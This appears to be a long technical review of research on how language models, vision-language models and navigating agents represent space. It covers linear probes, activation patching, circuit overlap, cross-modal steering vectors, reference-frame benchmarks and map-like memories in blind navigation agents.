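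If the model has three spatial axes, the vectors for "above" and "below" should be opposite, and the vector for "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues report both patterns. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At layer 24, the reported cosines are 0.96 for left and right, 0.45 for above and below, and 0.11 for in front and behind. The researchers presumably reversed one vector in each pair before comparing them, since their plots show left and right as opposites and they treat higher values as better. If so, left and right are nearly opposite, while in front and behind are almost at right angles.

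The pattern becomes much neater after principal component analysis, which keeps only the few dimensions along which the vectors vary most. All three pairs then come within about 12° of pointing in exactly opposite directions. The angle between "above and right" and the sum of "above" and "right" falls from 67° to 7°, or to 28° in a version that includes "in front" and "behind". The neat axes therefore exist in a small part of the activation space, and the vectors also differ in many dimensions that the analysis discards.

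A bigger problem is that every sentence states the relation. A probe can succeed by detecting the word "above", and a sentence containing both "above" and "right" could produce something like the sum of two vectors even if the model encoded only the presence of each word. The results show that the model's representations of relation words have an orderly geometry, but not that it infers where objects are.

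An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, avoided this problem by asking about positions that the text only implies. They wrote three kinds of multiple-choice task in English, Chinese and Arabic, and models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table gives the English results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Correct answers | Best R² of a linear probe |
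|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | How two objects are arranged, from 3–10 statements that never relate them directly | 49% | 0.37 |
| Orientation | The direction someone faces after 2–10 turns | 28% | about 0 |
| Movement programs | The final coordinates after 2–10 moves, rotations, reflections or similar steps | 62% | 0.40 |

The probes recovered some information about implied positions, but much less than a usable map would contain, and they recovered nothing about heading. The R² values also do not track how well the models answer. Probes did about as well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (R² of 0.38 for relations and 0.39 for movement programs), but the model gave the right answer at most 4% of the time in English. That is far below chance, so the model probably failed to answer in the required format.

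For movement programs, An and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the spatial code. They copied in activations from a run with a different spatial state, and the answers shifted towards that state. The effect was strongest in layers 14–18 and minimal in the final layers, where the probes' scores also fell. They therefore describe the representations as transient. This fading is not necessarily a weakness, because a model that has already chosen an answer no longer needs the coordinates. The decline also may not occur in every model. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the paper lists layer 31 as the best for most tasks, which does not fit a peak in the middle layers, and the model has fewer than 31 layers.

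An and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that 3–5% of features responded to spatial quantities, but only 12–18% of these features overlapped between tasks. The features that most influenced answers also differed considerably between languages. If the same problem in English and Chinese depends on partly different features, there is little reason to expect a sentence and a picture to depend on identical ones.

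The overlap figures may be too low, though, because the researchers trained autoencoders on the layers where each task's probe worked best, and separately trained autoencoders can divide the same information into different features. Removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on movement programs and 29% on orientation. Only the drop on movement programs is good evidence that the model uses these features, because accuracy on orientation was already close to chance before the removal.

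### Whether training on images changes text reasoning

VLMs tend to do better than their text-only counterparts on spatial questions posed entirely in words. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports 42.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 37.9% for Qwen3-8B. The paper attributes the gain to training on images, but a VLM's training can also include additional text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for a causal link. They averaged a model's representations of text tokens and of image tokens, and took the difference as a direction:

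v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

The next experiment projected this direction out of the activations while the model answered questions without images. In Chameleon-7B, which represents text and images with one vocabulary of tokens, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on navigation problems and rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a matching model without image training, reduced navigation accuracy by only 2 points.

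Image training therefore seems to have created this dependence in Chameleon, but not in every model family. Removing the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B still reduced performance on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on the controls. The direction is not exclusively spatial, since long tasks that involved tracking something non-spatial also partly depended on it.

Zhang and colleagues show that some spatial reasoning about text uses activations that image training introduced or strengthened. They do not identify a position code shared by text and images. The direction v separates text from pictures, not left from right, and the experiment does not compare the code for a described cup with the code for a pictured one.

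### Different components for text and pictures

A model can also use different components to answer the same question in text and image form. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on text and image versions of five tasks. For each task, they looked for the circuit, which is the smallest set of attention heads and individual neurons that accounts for at least 80% of the model's performance.

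In the one spatial task, the image version showed four coloured objects, and the model had to name, for example, the colour of the third from the left. The text version described a row containing "a green object, a yellow object, a yellow object and a cyan object" and asked the same question. The other tasks were counting, arithmetic, recalling facts and judging the mood of a scene.

To compare two circuits A and B, the researchers divided the number of components they share by the number in either:

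overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They then rescaled the overlap so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1. The average was 18%. This is lower than the share of components the circuits have in common, since two circuits of 100 components that share 30 have an unscaled overlap of 30/170, or about 18%. The overlap was close to zero where the model processes the picture or description, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

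Different components can still perform the same function, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the circuits between the image and text versions of each task. For example, they had the model answer a question about a text using the components that process the question in the image version. In all five tasks, performance stayed high when they swapped the components for the question or the answer, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped those that process the picture or description.

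The exchange shows that components found with pictures can process a question about text, and vice versa. But the researchers exchanged only the choice of components, not their activations, so no position information passed between pictures and text. Text and images could also share a code despite using different circuits, because two attention heads can write the same vector. If a shared code exists, the words of the question are a promising place to look for it, since the components there were interchangeable.

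The spatial task is also a weak test of spatial representation. Its text version lists the colours in order from left to right, so the third object from the left is the third in the list. A model can answer by counting, without representing a row of objects in space. Counting could also work for the pictures if the encoder supplies the objects' order.

Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers. They suspected that this happens too late to help, so they copied image-token activations from later layers back into earlier ones. This raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 points across tasks, closing about a third of the gap between text and pictures. The gains were smaller on the spatial task, which involves ordering objects. Qwen2-VL-7B was 86.8% accurate on the text and 74.2% on the pictures, and the edit added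 only 0.6 points. Gemma had a gap of 30 points and gained 1.5. Late alignment therefore explains little of why these two models do worse at ordering objects in pictures.

### Steering vectors that cross between modalities

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found more in common between the modalities. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which uses the same weights to generate text and images, one token at a time. For each of eight concepts, they built 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and 100 pairs of images that differed in the same way. They averaged the differences in activations within the pairs to get one steering vector from text and another from images. They then added each vector to the tokens the model was generating, both in the vector's own modality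 and in the other.

A separate language model compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged whether it showed more of the intended concept. Zeng and colleagues averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths and calculated

recovery = success of the vector from the other modality / success of the modality's own vector

A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the modality's own vector. The table gives results for the middle layers of UniAR, the model with the strongest transfer, along with the cosine between the text and image vectors.

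| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad/happy) | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Age (young/old) | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness (clean/dirty) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos (peaceful/chaotic) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Colour (blue/red) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Size (small/large) | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Depth (far/near) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
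| Side (left/right) | 0.07 | – | −0.02 |

The vectors for left and right, the clearest spatial concept in the set, barely transferred between text and images. Averaged over models and layers, recovery was 0.08 from text to images and 0.01 from images to text. But this is weak evidence against a shared code, because the vectors also mostly failed within their own modality. The table has no value for left and right in text because UniAR's text vector hardly worked. The best result within a modality was moderate success at steering UniAR's images with image vectors.

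The method is poorly suited to studying how models represent position. To get one vector per picture, the researchers averaged the activations of all its tokens. If each token's activation is the sum of a content vector and a position vector, moving a cup from left to right changes which tokens contain the cup but not the average. The steering step has a similar flaw because it adds the same vector to every image token, which does not distinguish one side of the picture from the other. In the text experiments, the models described a day in the city, a task that hardly requires mentioning left or right. A fairer test would take the vector from the cup's tokens, or from the word "cup" in a question.

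Depth vectors did transfer, with an average recovery of 0.93 from text to images and 0.82 from images to text. In the image pairs, however, the "near" subject filled most of the frame and the "far" subject took up a tiny part of it, so depth was mixed with apparent size. Apparent size alone probably does not explain the effect on text, because vectors from the size pairs had much less effect there (0.32). The depth vectors seem to capture something closer to "close-up" and "distant", a spatial property relative to the camera. But they do not give an object's coordinates, and nobody moved the camera to test what they are relative to.

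Recovery also makes transferred vectors look somewhat better than a comparison at equal strength would. Zeng and colleagues chose the range of strengths separately for each setting, up to the point where outputs broke down. When steering images, they applied text vectors at 1.5 to about 3 times the strength they used for image vectors.

### Parallel directions in separate regions

Zeng and colleagues found that text and images occupy separate regions of activation space. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy picture is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad picture. Steering can still transfer between text and images because a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset between the regions cancels out.

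The following example uses invented activations with three entries. The first depends on the modality, and the other two depend on which side the cup is on.

| | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the right | (10, 1, 0) | (−10, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Cup on the left | (10, −1, 0) | (−10, −0.8, −0.6) |
| Right minus left | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1.6, 1.2) |

The representation of a picture with the cup on the right is 2 units from that of a picture with the cup on the left, but about 20 units from that of a sentence saying the cup is on the right. Even so, the vector from "left" to "right" points in a similar direction for pictures and sentences, with a cosine of 0.8.

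Suppose that later layers calculate 0.8 times the second entry plus 0.6 times the third, and the model answers "right" if the result is positive. For the picture of the cup on the left, the result is −1. Adding the text vector (0, 2, 0) changes the activation to (−10, 1.2, −0.6) and the result to 0.6, so the model answers "right". The vector changes the cup's represented position from left to right without making the activation resemble one produced by text.

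This is how the results on circuits and on steering can both be true. One set of heads may write the cup's side into these entries when the model processes a sentence, and another set may do so when it processes a picture. The circuits would then barely overlap, but they would write similar directions. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the example shows only that the findings are compatible, not that any one model has both properties.

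A probe trained on text can fail on images even when both share a direction, because their activations lie in different regions. For example, a probe trained only on the sentences might calculate 0.1 times the activation's first entry, plus the second, minus 1. This gives 1 for the cup on the right and −1 for the cup on the left, so the probe classifies both sentences correctly. For the pictures it gives −1.2 and −2.8, so the probe classifies both as "left". Subtracting each modality's average activation before training and testing makes the first entry zero everywhere, and the probe then classifies both pictures correctly.

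Patching has the same problem. Copying the whole text activation (10, 1, 0) into a run on a picture changes the modality entry from −10 to 10, which could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to position. Copying only the second and third entries gives (−10, 1, 0), which is still similar to the activations for pictures.

A vector from one modality can work in the other even when the two modalities' vectors are not parallel. Across the three models, the similarity of the two vectors was only moderately correlated with recovery (a rank correlation of 0.38). In UniAR, the text and image vectors for depth are almost at right angles, yet each worked nearly as well in the other modality as that modality's own vector. This could happen if later layers computed how near an object is by adding the second and third entries of a vector. The vectors (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) would then have the same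 effect despite being at right angles, and a probe that reads only the second entry would miss (0, 0, 2).

Steering can succeed even when the model uses separate codes for text and images, if later layers treat those codes alike. A direct test needs both a probe, to check whether the model encodes a position along the same direction for descriptions and pictures, and a patch, to check whether its answers depend on that direction.

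## Changing viewpoint: viewer-centred, object-centred and world-centred answers

A shared representation of "left" for pictures and sentences is of limited use if it always means the camera's left. The model must also be able to convert it to another person's viewpoint, an object's own axes or a frame fixed to the room.

### One chair and three meanings of "left"

A camera looks north at a chair 3 m away, and the chair faces the camera. A person stands 2 m from the chair, on the right of the picture, and faces the chair. Three objects lie 1 m from the chair: a ball on the left of the picture, a bag between the chair and the camera, and a lamp between the chair and the person. Which of them is "left of the chair"?

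In the camera frame, the answer is the ball. From the person's viewpoint, the answer is the bag, because the person looks across the scene from right to left, so the camera's side of the chair is on their left. For somebody sitting in the chair, the answer is the lamp.

On a floor plan whose coordinates are metres to the camera's right and metres ahead of it, the chair is at c = (0, 3). Let r be an arrow of length 1 that points to the right of the camera, the person or the chair. An object at p then lies

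r · (p − c)

metres to the right of the chair, and a negative result means left. The bag is at (0, 2), so p − c = (0, −1). The person's right-hand side points away from the camera, so r = (0, 1) and the result is −1, or 1 m to the left. The camera has r = (1, 0) and the chair has r = (−1, 0). Both give 0, so in those frames the bag is neither left nor right.

| Object | From the camera | From the person | Along the chair's own axes | In the room |
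|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | left | behind | right | west |
| Bag | in front | left | in front | south |
| Lamp | right | in front | left | east |

A model might answer "the ball" whichever viewpoint the question names, for several reasons. It may not represent the layout well enough, for example because it does not encode which way the chair faces. It may represent the layout and the chair's direction but be unable to rotate them to the viewpoint named. Or it may interpret every question as being about the view in the picture. Each would produce the same wrong answer, so the failure alone does not show that the model lacks a spatial frame.

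### Which frame models assume

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, measured which spatial frame a model assumes when a question doesn't specify one. Their benchmark, COMFORT, uses computer-generated images in which one object circles another in steps of 10°. In one set, both objects are balls, which have no front. In the other, a basketball circles something with a front, such as a car or a dog, and the scene also contains a person whose viewpoint differs from the camera's. Nine VLMs answered questions of the form "Is the basketball to the left of the car?"

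Models tend to answer "yes" too often, so the researchers also examined the probabilities behind the answers. They took the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together, and rescaled it so that a model's lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. They then compared this with

λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

where θ is the angle between the object's actual direction and the direction in the question. An object exactly to the left should score 1 for "left", one 60° away from that direction 0.75, and one on the opposite side 0. The error is the root mean square difference between the model's curve and λ. Each frame predicts a different curve for the same images, so the frame with the smallest error is the one the model seems to assume.

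Six of the nine models clearly favoured the camera frame. GPT-4o, for example, had an error of 0.35 for the camera frame and 0.51 for each of the other two, the object's own axes and the other person's viewpoint. Random answers gave 0.46. The remaining three, all from the BLIP family, showed no preference, but they made many mistakes about which objects were in the picture, so their results are weak evidence about frames.

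The same six models followed the English convention for "in front" and "behind". English speakers call the nearer of two balls the one in front, but keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers usually apply their own axes unchanged, so the farther ball is in front. The Tamil convention rotates the axes by 180°, so the nearer ball is in front and left and right are swapped. When Lee and colleagues questioned GPT-4o in Tamil and Hausa, its answers still fitted the English convention best. Machine translation of the questions may have contributed to this result.

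When the question named the other person's or the object's viewpoint, all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the problem was the wording, since adding "From the camera's viewpoint", which names the frame most models already assumed, also reduced accuracy, by 7 points for XComposer2 and 15 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The models may also have failed to convert from one viewpoint to another. GLaMM scored 47.2% whichever viewpoint the question named, exactly what a model would score by always answering "yes".

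Some questions also have more than one right answer. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Find the plant right of the sofa" for a sofa that faces the observer. The observer's right is the sofa's left, so a test that accepts only one reading counts the other as an error. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models to state the relation in both frames.

### Does the picture get in the way?

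In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B relies on images to answer such questions by giving it the multiple-choice questions of ViewSpatial-Bench with and without them. Without the images, performance fell by 14.8% on questions about the camera's view but rose by 1.1% on questions the paper calls allocentric. These are object-centred, because they ask for directions from the viewpoint of a person in the scene.

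The researchers conclude that the picture misleads the model. Captions rarely specify whether "left" is the viewer's or the object's, so training ties the word to the left side of the image. But even with images, the model scored only 36%, 36% and 26% on the three object-centred tasks, where guessing gives 25%, so removing the images could not have lowered its scores much. A model that could not convert between frames would benefit just as little from the picture.

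They do the conversion outside the VLM. Separate vision models estimate the objects' 3D positions and which way the reference person or object faces. The system then converts the positions to that reference's frame, as in the chair example but in 3D. The VLM receives the resulting coordinates as text, without the picture. Across six object-centred tasks, this method raised the average score from 32.9% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39.8% to 50.8% for GPT-4o. Guessing gives 34%. Restoring the picture at the last step changed the average by only about 1.5%, so the picture does little harm once the conversion is done.

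Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, found a clearer failure when LLaVA-1.5-13B had to judge directions from the viewpoint of a figure in the picture. The model was always right when the figure's view roughly matched the camera's and always wrong when the two views were opposed. Guessing would not produce this pattern, so the model must have located the objects and answered in the camera frame. The activity of some hidden units also changed gradually with the figure's angle, but Leonard and Murray did not test whether the model's answers depended on those units.

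After training with extra tokens for the positions of the figure's shoulders and hips and the direction of its body, the model was right in at least 95% of the opposed cases on average. The test was small, since its scores move in steps of 10 points. The model may originally have failed because it did not convert to the figure's viewpoint, but it would have made the same errors if it had ignored the words "from the figure's viewpoint".

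*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored only 52–57% on spatial questions at every angle between the viewer and the figure. A model that always used the camera frame would do well when the two views nearly matched, so reliance on that frame cannot explain this failure.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand that viewpoints differ, using pictures of a toy monkey behind an upright card with characters such as "81". When asked what the monkey sees, 103 models gave the expected answer 9% of the time on average, and 76% of all answers repeated the camera's view. In a follow-up with 24 models, the models correctly recognised that the monkey's view was different in 90.4% of answers. But they scored only 26.1% when asked just to rotate the characters, where guessing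 gives 25%, and 10.3% on the full task. This suggests that models mainly struggle to work out what the other view looks like, not to recognise that it differs.

But the expected answers are questionable. From behind, an upright card shows its blank back or, if the print shows through, a mirror image. The researchers instead turned the text upside down, so "nod" becomes "pou", as it would for a person across a table from a card lying flat. Repeating the camera's view is still wrong, but the low scores are not a clean measure of the ability to change viewpoint.

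Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in their benchmark RotOutBench by asking what a picture would show after a 180° rotation in its own plane. Many VLMs could recognise the relevant content in both the original and the rotated picture but could not predict the rotated result from the original, so they failed at the rotation itself.

### Building a layout from several pictures

A single photograph rarely shows a whole room, so a world-centred layout usually requires several views. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 questions about groups of pictures. In its Rotation set, the camera turns on the spot. In Around, it moves around a group of objects that partly hide each other, and in Among, each picture shows the same central object in front of a different neighbour. The questions are about things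 outside the current view, such as what would be on the left after a turn.

The best of 17 models scored 47.6%, compared with 32.4% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 93.3% on Rotation but only 34.2% on Among and 41.6% on Around. The conversion p' = Rp + t may explain the gap. When the camera turns on the spot, t is zero, and the model only needs to track the order of the views. When the camera also moves, an object's new direction depends on its distance, so the model has to combine the views into a layout.

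Wang, Yin and colleagues then tested whether giving Qwen2.5-VL-3B a correct map of the objects and cameras would help. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 32.0% when the map replaced the pictures, but rose to 41.4% when the model could also reason in writing about the map. The maps the model drew itself matched the true arrangement in fewer than 8% of cases. It therefore struggled both to form a layout and to use one. Training the model to draw a map and then reason about it raised accuracy to 57.8%, and adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 61.3%.

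*Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) best separates the possible causes. It tests models on MindCube without a map, with a map of the true positions and headings of objects and cameras, and with that map loaded into a physics engine. In the last condition, the model writes commands to turn or move a virtual camera, and the engine returns distances and views. The table gives accuracy in percent.

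| Model | No map | True map | True map and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.5 | 41.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 | 71.8 | 98.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.7 | 81.3 | 94.1 |

Giving Qwen3.5-27B the correct layout raised its accuracy by 19 points, and adding the engine raised it by another 26. The model still had to understand the question to choose the right commands, so misreading the question can explain very few of its errors on this benchmark. When the engine used positions estimated from the pictures instead of the true ones, accuracy was 71.1%, so layout errors lowered accuracy by about 27 points even when the engine handled the change of viewpoint.

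Kimi K2.5 gained more from the map than from the engine, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only from the engine. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got 43% of answers wrong with both the map and the engine, so it often failed to choose the right commands or interpret the results.

A map written as coordinates may also be harder for a model to use than its own internal representation. The low scores with a true map therefore show that models have trouble converting coordinates they are given, but they might still be able to convert positions they have extracted from pictures. Testing whether they can requires looking inside the model.

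### Viewpoint inside the model

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied how models track viewpoint in problems posed entirely in words. For example, you see a plant, turn left 90° and see a bin, then turn right 90°. What do you see now? The answer is the plant. The problems have two to five turns, all in multiples of 90°, and the right answer is "unknown" if you end up facing a direction you haven't faced before. People solved all of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.7% when it had to answer immediately.

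Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states them. Probing for the direction the viewer faces after several turns is more informative, because the model has to combine the turns to work it out. This direction is also world-centred, since it is defined relative to the starting direction. Probes recovered it much less accurately, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B their accuracy rose over the first 20 of 28 layers and then declined.

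Yang and colleagues next patched single attention heads from a run in which the last turn went the opposite way, keeping the other heads fixed. Only a few heads, mostly in layers 21–28, had much effect on the answer. One attended to all the possible answers, and others concentrated on the answer the model eventually gave. They conclude that the model encodes its viewpoint but fails to bind it to the object seen in that direction.

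They then retrained only the 32 most influential heads, which raised accuracy from 48.7% to 78.7%. Retraining the whole model raised accuracy to 96.3%, but it lowered the score on BBH, a test of general reasoning, by 13.4 points, whereas retraining only those heads lowered it by 0.8. The selective retraining used only text, yet it also raised the score on *SpinBench*, a benchmark of perspective taking with pictures, from 44.8% to 48.4%.

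This repair shows that the rest of the network already supplied much of the information needed. It does not prove that binding was the problem, because the retrained heads could have learned to add up the turns themselves. A better test would select problems where a probe reads the correct final direction and check how often the model still names the wrong object.

Some errors may not be spatial. One attention head in layer 27 attended strongly to the word "unknown", and disabling it reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. Qwen3-VL-32B's score also rose from 70.0% to 96.6% when it wrote out its reasoning, so a model that fails to convert a viewpoint in one step can still do it reliably in several.

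In *Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?*, LLaVA-1.5-7B had to decide from pictures whether two three-dimensional objects were the same or mirror images. Its decision margin, a measure of how strongly it favoured one answer, varied with the angle between the objects, mainly when they were the same. The paper identifies a direction in the model's hidden activations that varies with this angle. Projecting out that direction made the margin depend less on the angle, and stronger edits reduced this dependence further.

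The model's decisions therefore depend on information about the angle, but it may not be rotating one object to match the other. Two pictures of an object look less alike as the angle grows, so a model that only compared their appearance could show the same effect. The paper draws no strong conclusion about human-like mental rotation.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested whether models fail to judge orientation because their vision encoders discard it. Linear probes on encoder features recovered rotation angles with an average error below 3°, although the full models failed when asked for the angle. But each probe was trained on rotated copies of one picture and tested on other rotations of the same picture, often only 1° from a training example. For one model, a probe had around 500,000 or more inputs but only 144 rotated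 copies to train on. The result shows that the features change systematically as a picture rotates, but not that they encode orientation in a way that works for new objects.

### Newer models

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a world-centred layout. It adapts a clinical test of human spatial memory. The model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then has to find the same place among four pictures taken from another direction, with different colours and textures, so matching appearance is not enough. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% of the time when it changed by 45° or more. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65% and 39%, and a human observer scored 100% and 82%.

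Frey also varied how much the wrong landscapes differed from the right one. The difference between layouts i and j, each with K peaks, is

D(i, j) = min over φ of (1/K) Σ_k ‖R(φ)p_ik − p_jk‖

The distance between two layouts is the average distance between matching peaks after rotating one layout to best fit the other. When the typical distance to the most similar wrong layout grew from 6.8 m to 31.4 m, accuracy after a change of viewpoint rose to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The accuracy of the open models tested did not change significantly.

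Frey concludes that the two stronger models have a map, but a coarse one. The improvement shows that they use some information about layout that still holds when the viewpoint changes, but this could be less than a map. If only one of the four landscapes has two peaks close together, a model can find the right answer just by noticing that pair. With the more similar landscapes, the models' errors were also spread about evenly over the three wrong options, whereas in 10 of the human's 14 errors the human chose the option closest to the right layout. A coarse map would tend to produce the human pattern, unless all three wrong options were too similar for the model to tell apart.

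Models tested in September 2026 still made errors when they had to change viewpoint. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher.

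## Maps in the memory of navigating agents

The models in the viewpoint tests received all their pictures at once, but an agent walking through a building gathers information over hundreds of steps. What it can no longer sense can affect its next step only through memory. Researchers have therefore looked for maps in the memories of such agents, including agents that cannot see.

### Finding the way without seeing

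Wijmans and colleagues trained their blind agents in scans of 483 real buildings and tested them in 18 others. The agents sensed only their own motion, given as their position and heading relative to the start. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there. Nothing in the network or the training favoured a map. In 95.1% of test episodes, the agents stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

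To measure how direct the paths were, the researchers averaged the following score over all episodes:

SPL = S · d / max(l, d)

An agent that fails scores 0, and one that succeeds scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took. An agent that walks 16 m when the shortest path is 10 m scores 62.5%. The blind agents averaged 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera. A simple program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46%, even when it was given the direction to turn at each wall. The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, but they evidently did more than follow them.

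Agents without memory almost never reached the goal. To find out how far back it matters, the researchers rebuilt the agents' memory from only the last k observations. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent covers 89 m on average. Restarting the memory partway through an episode puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, which could exaggerate the effect. But agents trained with a fixed memory of 256 steps also did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

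The memory includes information about collisions. The agents have no sense of touch, but they can infer a collision when a forward step changes their position less than usual. A linear probe on the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy when it used only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers. To be a map, the memory would also have to record where the collisions happened.

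### Moving a memory into another agent

To test whether an agent's memory describes the building, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent reach its goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design. They sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. They had trained it to use such memories, but only in other buildings, so all the information it started with about the test building came from the copied memory.

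The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's, but this difference overstates the value of the memory. The researchers left out episodes in which the first agent had failed, which gave all the second agents an advantage over it. Without those episodes, the first agent's own average would have been about 66%. The memory's contribution is better estimated by comparison with second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network moved along the same path. They scored about 13 points lower than the agent with the first agent's memory.

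Much of the gain came from skipping detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the first agents' paths contained at least one loop. These loops averaged 8 m in length, and the second agent left out many of them. It also crossed places the first agent had not visited, for example by cutting a corner. In episodes where the first agent's path had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 32 cm from the nearest point of that path, which is only slightly more than one step. An agent without the memory would also stray from the path.

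The transplant helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start. A stored list of turns would not explain this unless the agent could reverse it. In another test, the second agent often completed trips of up to 5 m even without receiving its position or heading.

### Reading a floor plan

The researchers also trained a nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan of free and blocked space within 2.5 m of the agent's path, using the agent's final memory. They scored the plans by intersection over union, the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. The plans scored 32.5% on average, against 12.5% for plans decoded from the memory of an untrained network. Not everything in the plans came from the memory, because the decoder had learned from many buildings what floor plans look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for instance, the decoder tended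 to add a parallel wall, as in a corridor. But this general knowledge can't explain the whole score, since plans decoded from the untrained network's memory scored much lower.

Another decoder estimated the agent's earlier positions. For positions 100 steps back, its average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when it received the memory of a different episode. It was less accurate for positions on detours, so the memory seems to keep mainly the useful parts of a path. The second agent may have skipped the loops because the memory it received contained little about them, which is a simpler explanation than that it used a map to find a shorter way.

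These experiments show separately that the map can be decoded and that it is used. The decoder finds a floor plan in the memory, and the transplant shows that an agent trained to use the memory can walk shorter paths with it. Neither experiment changed the floor plan, for example by adding a wall to the memory to see whether the agent would walk around it.

### Which frame the memory uses

The agents' inputs were already in coordinates fixed at the start, so the network did not have to discover a frame. It only had to learn where the obstacles were in those coordinates.

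The decoded plans are world-centred, but the agent may not have stored them that way. The nonlinear decoder could have produced them from a body-centred layout and the agent's position and heading.

On the return trip, the experimenter could test which frame the transplanted memory uses by rotating all the coordinates that the second agent receives by 90°, including its heading. The rotated coordinates are consistent with each other, so an agent with an empty memory would navigate as well as before. If the transplanted memory holds obstacles in the old start-based coordinates, the agent should look for openings a quarter turn away from where they are. If the memory holds a body-centred layout, the rotation should do little harm.

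Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single building, with coordinates fixed to that building instead of the starting point. These agents took almost perfectly direct paths (an SPL of 99%) and did not follow walls, but in new buildings they never reached the goal. Because the coordinates were the same in every episode, the network could store the building in its weights instead of mapping it each time. The researchers describe this as memorising the shortest paths. The failure in new buildings does not prove that these agents lacked a map, since even a perfect map of one building is useless in another. Blocking a familiar passage would be a more informative test of whether they had one.

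Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that even the agents that could navigate new buildings do not have a cognitive map as O'Keefe and Nadel define it. That definition requires an agent to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is.

### Agents with cameras

A robot with a camera sees obstacles relative to itself. Conventional mapping software explicitly converts these views into one map frame, but a network trained end to end has to learn the conversion implicitly (*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

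It is less clear that sighted agents build maps. Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, and two measures of their quality disagreed. The trained agent's floor plans scored slightly worse than an untrained agent's on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%). Transplanting the trained agent's memory into a second agent would not have settled this, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves little room for improvement. They may also need less of a map, since they can look again.

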